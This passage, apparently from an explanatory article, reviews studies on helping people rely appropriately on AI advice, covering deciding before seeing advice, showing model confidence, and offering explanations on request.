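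Other evidence on deciding before seeing a model's advice is mixed. Ben Green and Yiling Chen found in 2019 that it improved people's decisions. In a 2022 study by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, veterinary radiologists read X-rays of animals with AI advice. Those who first recorded their own opinion were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Deciding first can therefore lead people to rely on advice too little instead of too much. The participants who predicted student dropouts all decided first, and they rejected correct advice in 52% of disagreements. The longer they had spent on their first decision, the less likely they were to change it.

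Deciding first therefore makes most sense when users tend to approve whatever the model suggests or are about as accurate as the model. If the model is much more accurate, anything that makes people stick to their own opinion will probably do more harm than good. Deciding first also can't stop a persuasive explanation from misleading people. Even after inexperienced participants had made their own decision, the texts about students persuaded them to accept wrong advice 73% of the time.

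Another option is to tell people how likely the advice is to be correct. Mishra and colleagues note that methods that have helped people separate good advice from bad mostly do this, by showing the model's uncertainty or the kinds of cases it gets wrong. For their task, they suggest showing the partial verdicts only when these conflict, and explaining what the conflict means for the model's reliability. This would avoid falsely reassuring people when the verdicts agree, but it would be useful only if conflicts predict errors, and they haven't yet tested it. Showing the model's confidence doesn't always work either. In the 2024 dermatology study, Chanda and colleagues found that clinicians trusted diagnoses shown as uncertain just as much as those shown as confident.

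Systems could also provide explanations only on request. This would save time, and people who disagree with a model seem more willing to examine its reasons. Buçinca and colleagues' study offers some evidence for this approach, but its button revealed the advice and the explanation together, so it didn't test what happens when people see the advice immediately and can ask for reasons if they disagree. Spillner and colleagues plan to let users choose whether to see explanations. Even if explanations on request help with disagreements, they will rarely help people catch mistakes they share with the model.
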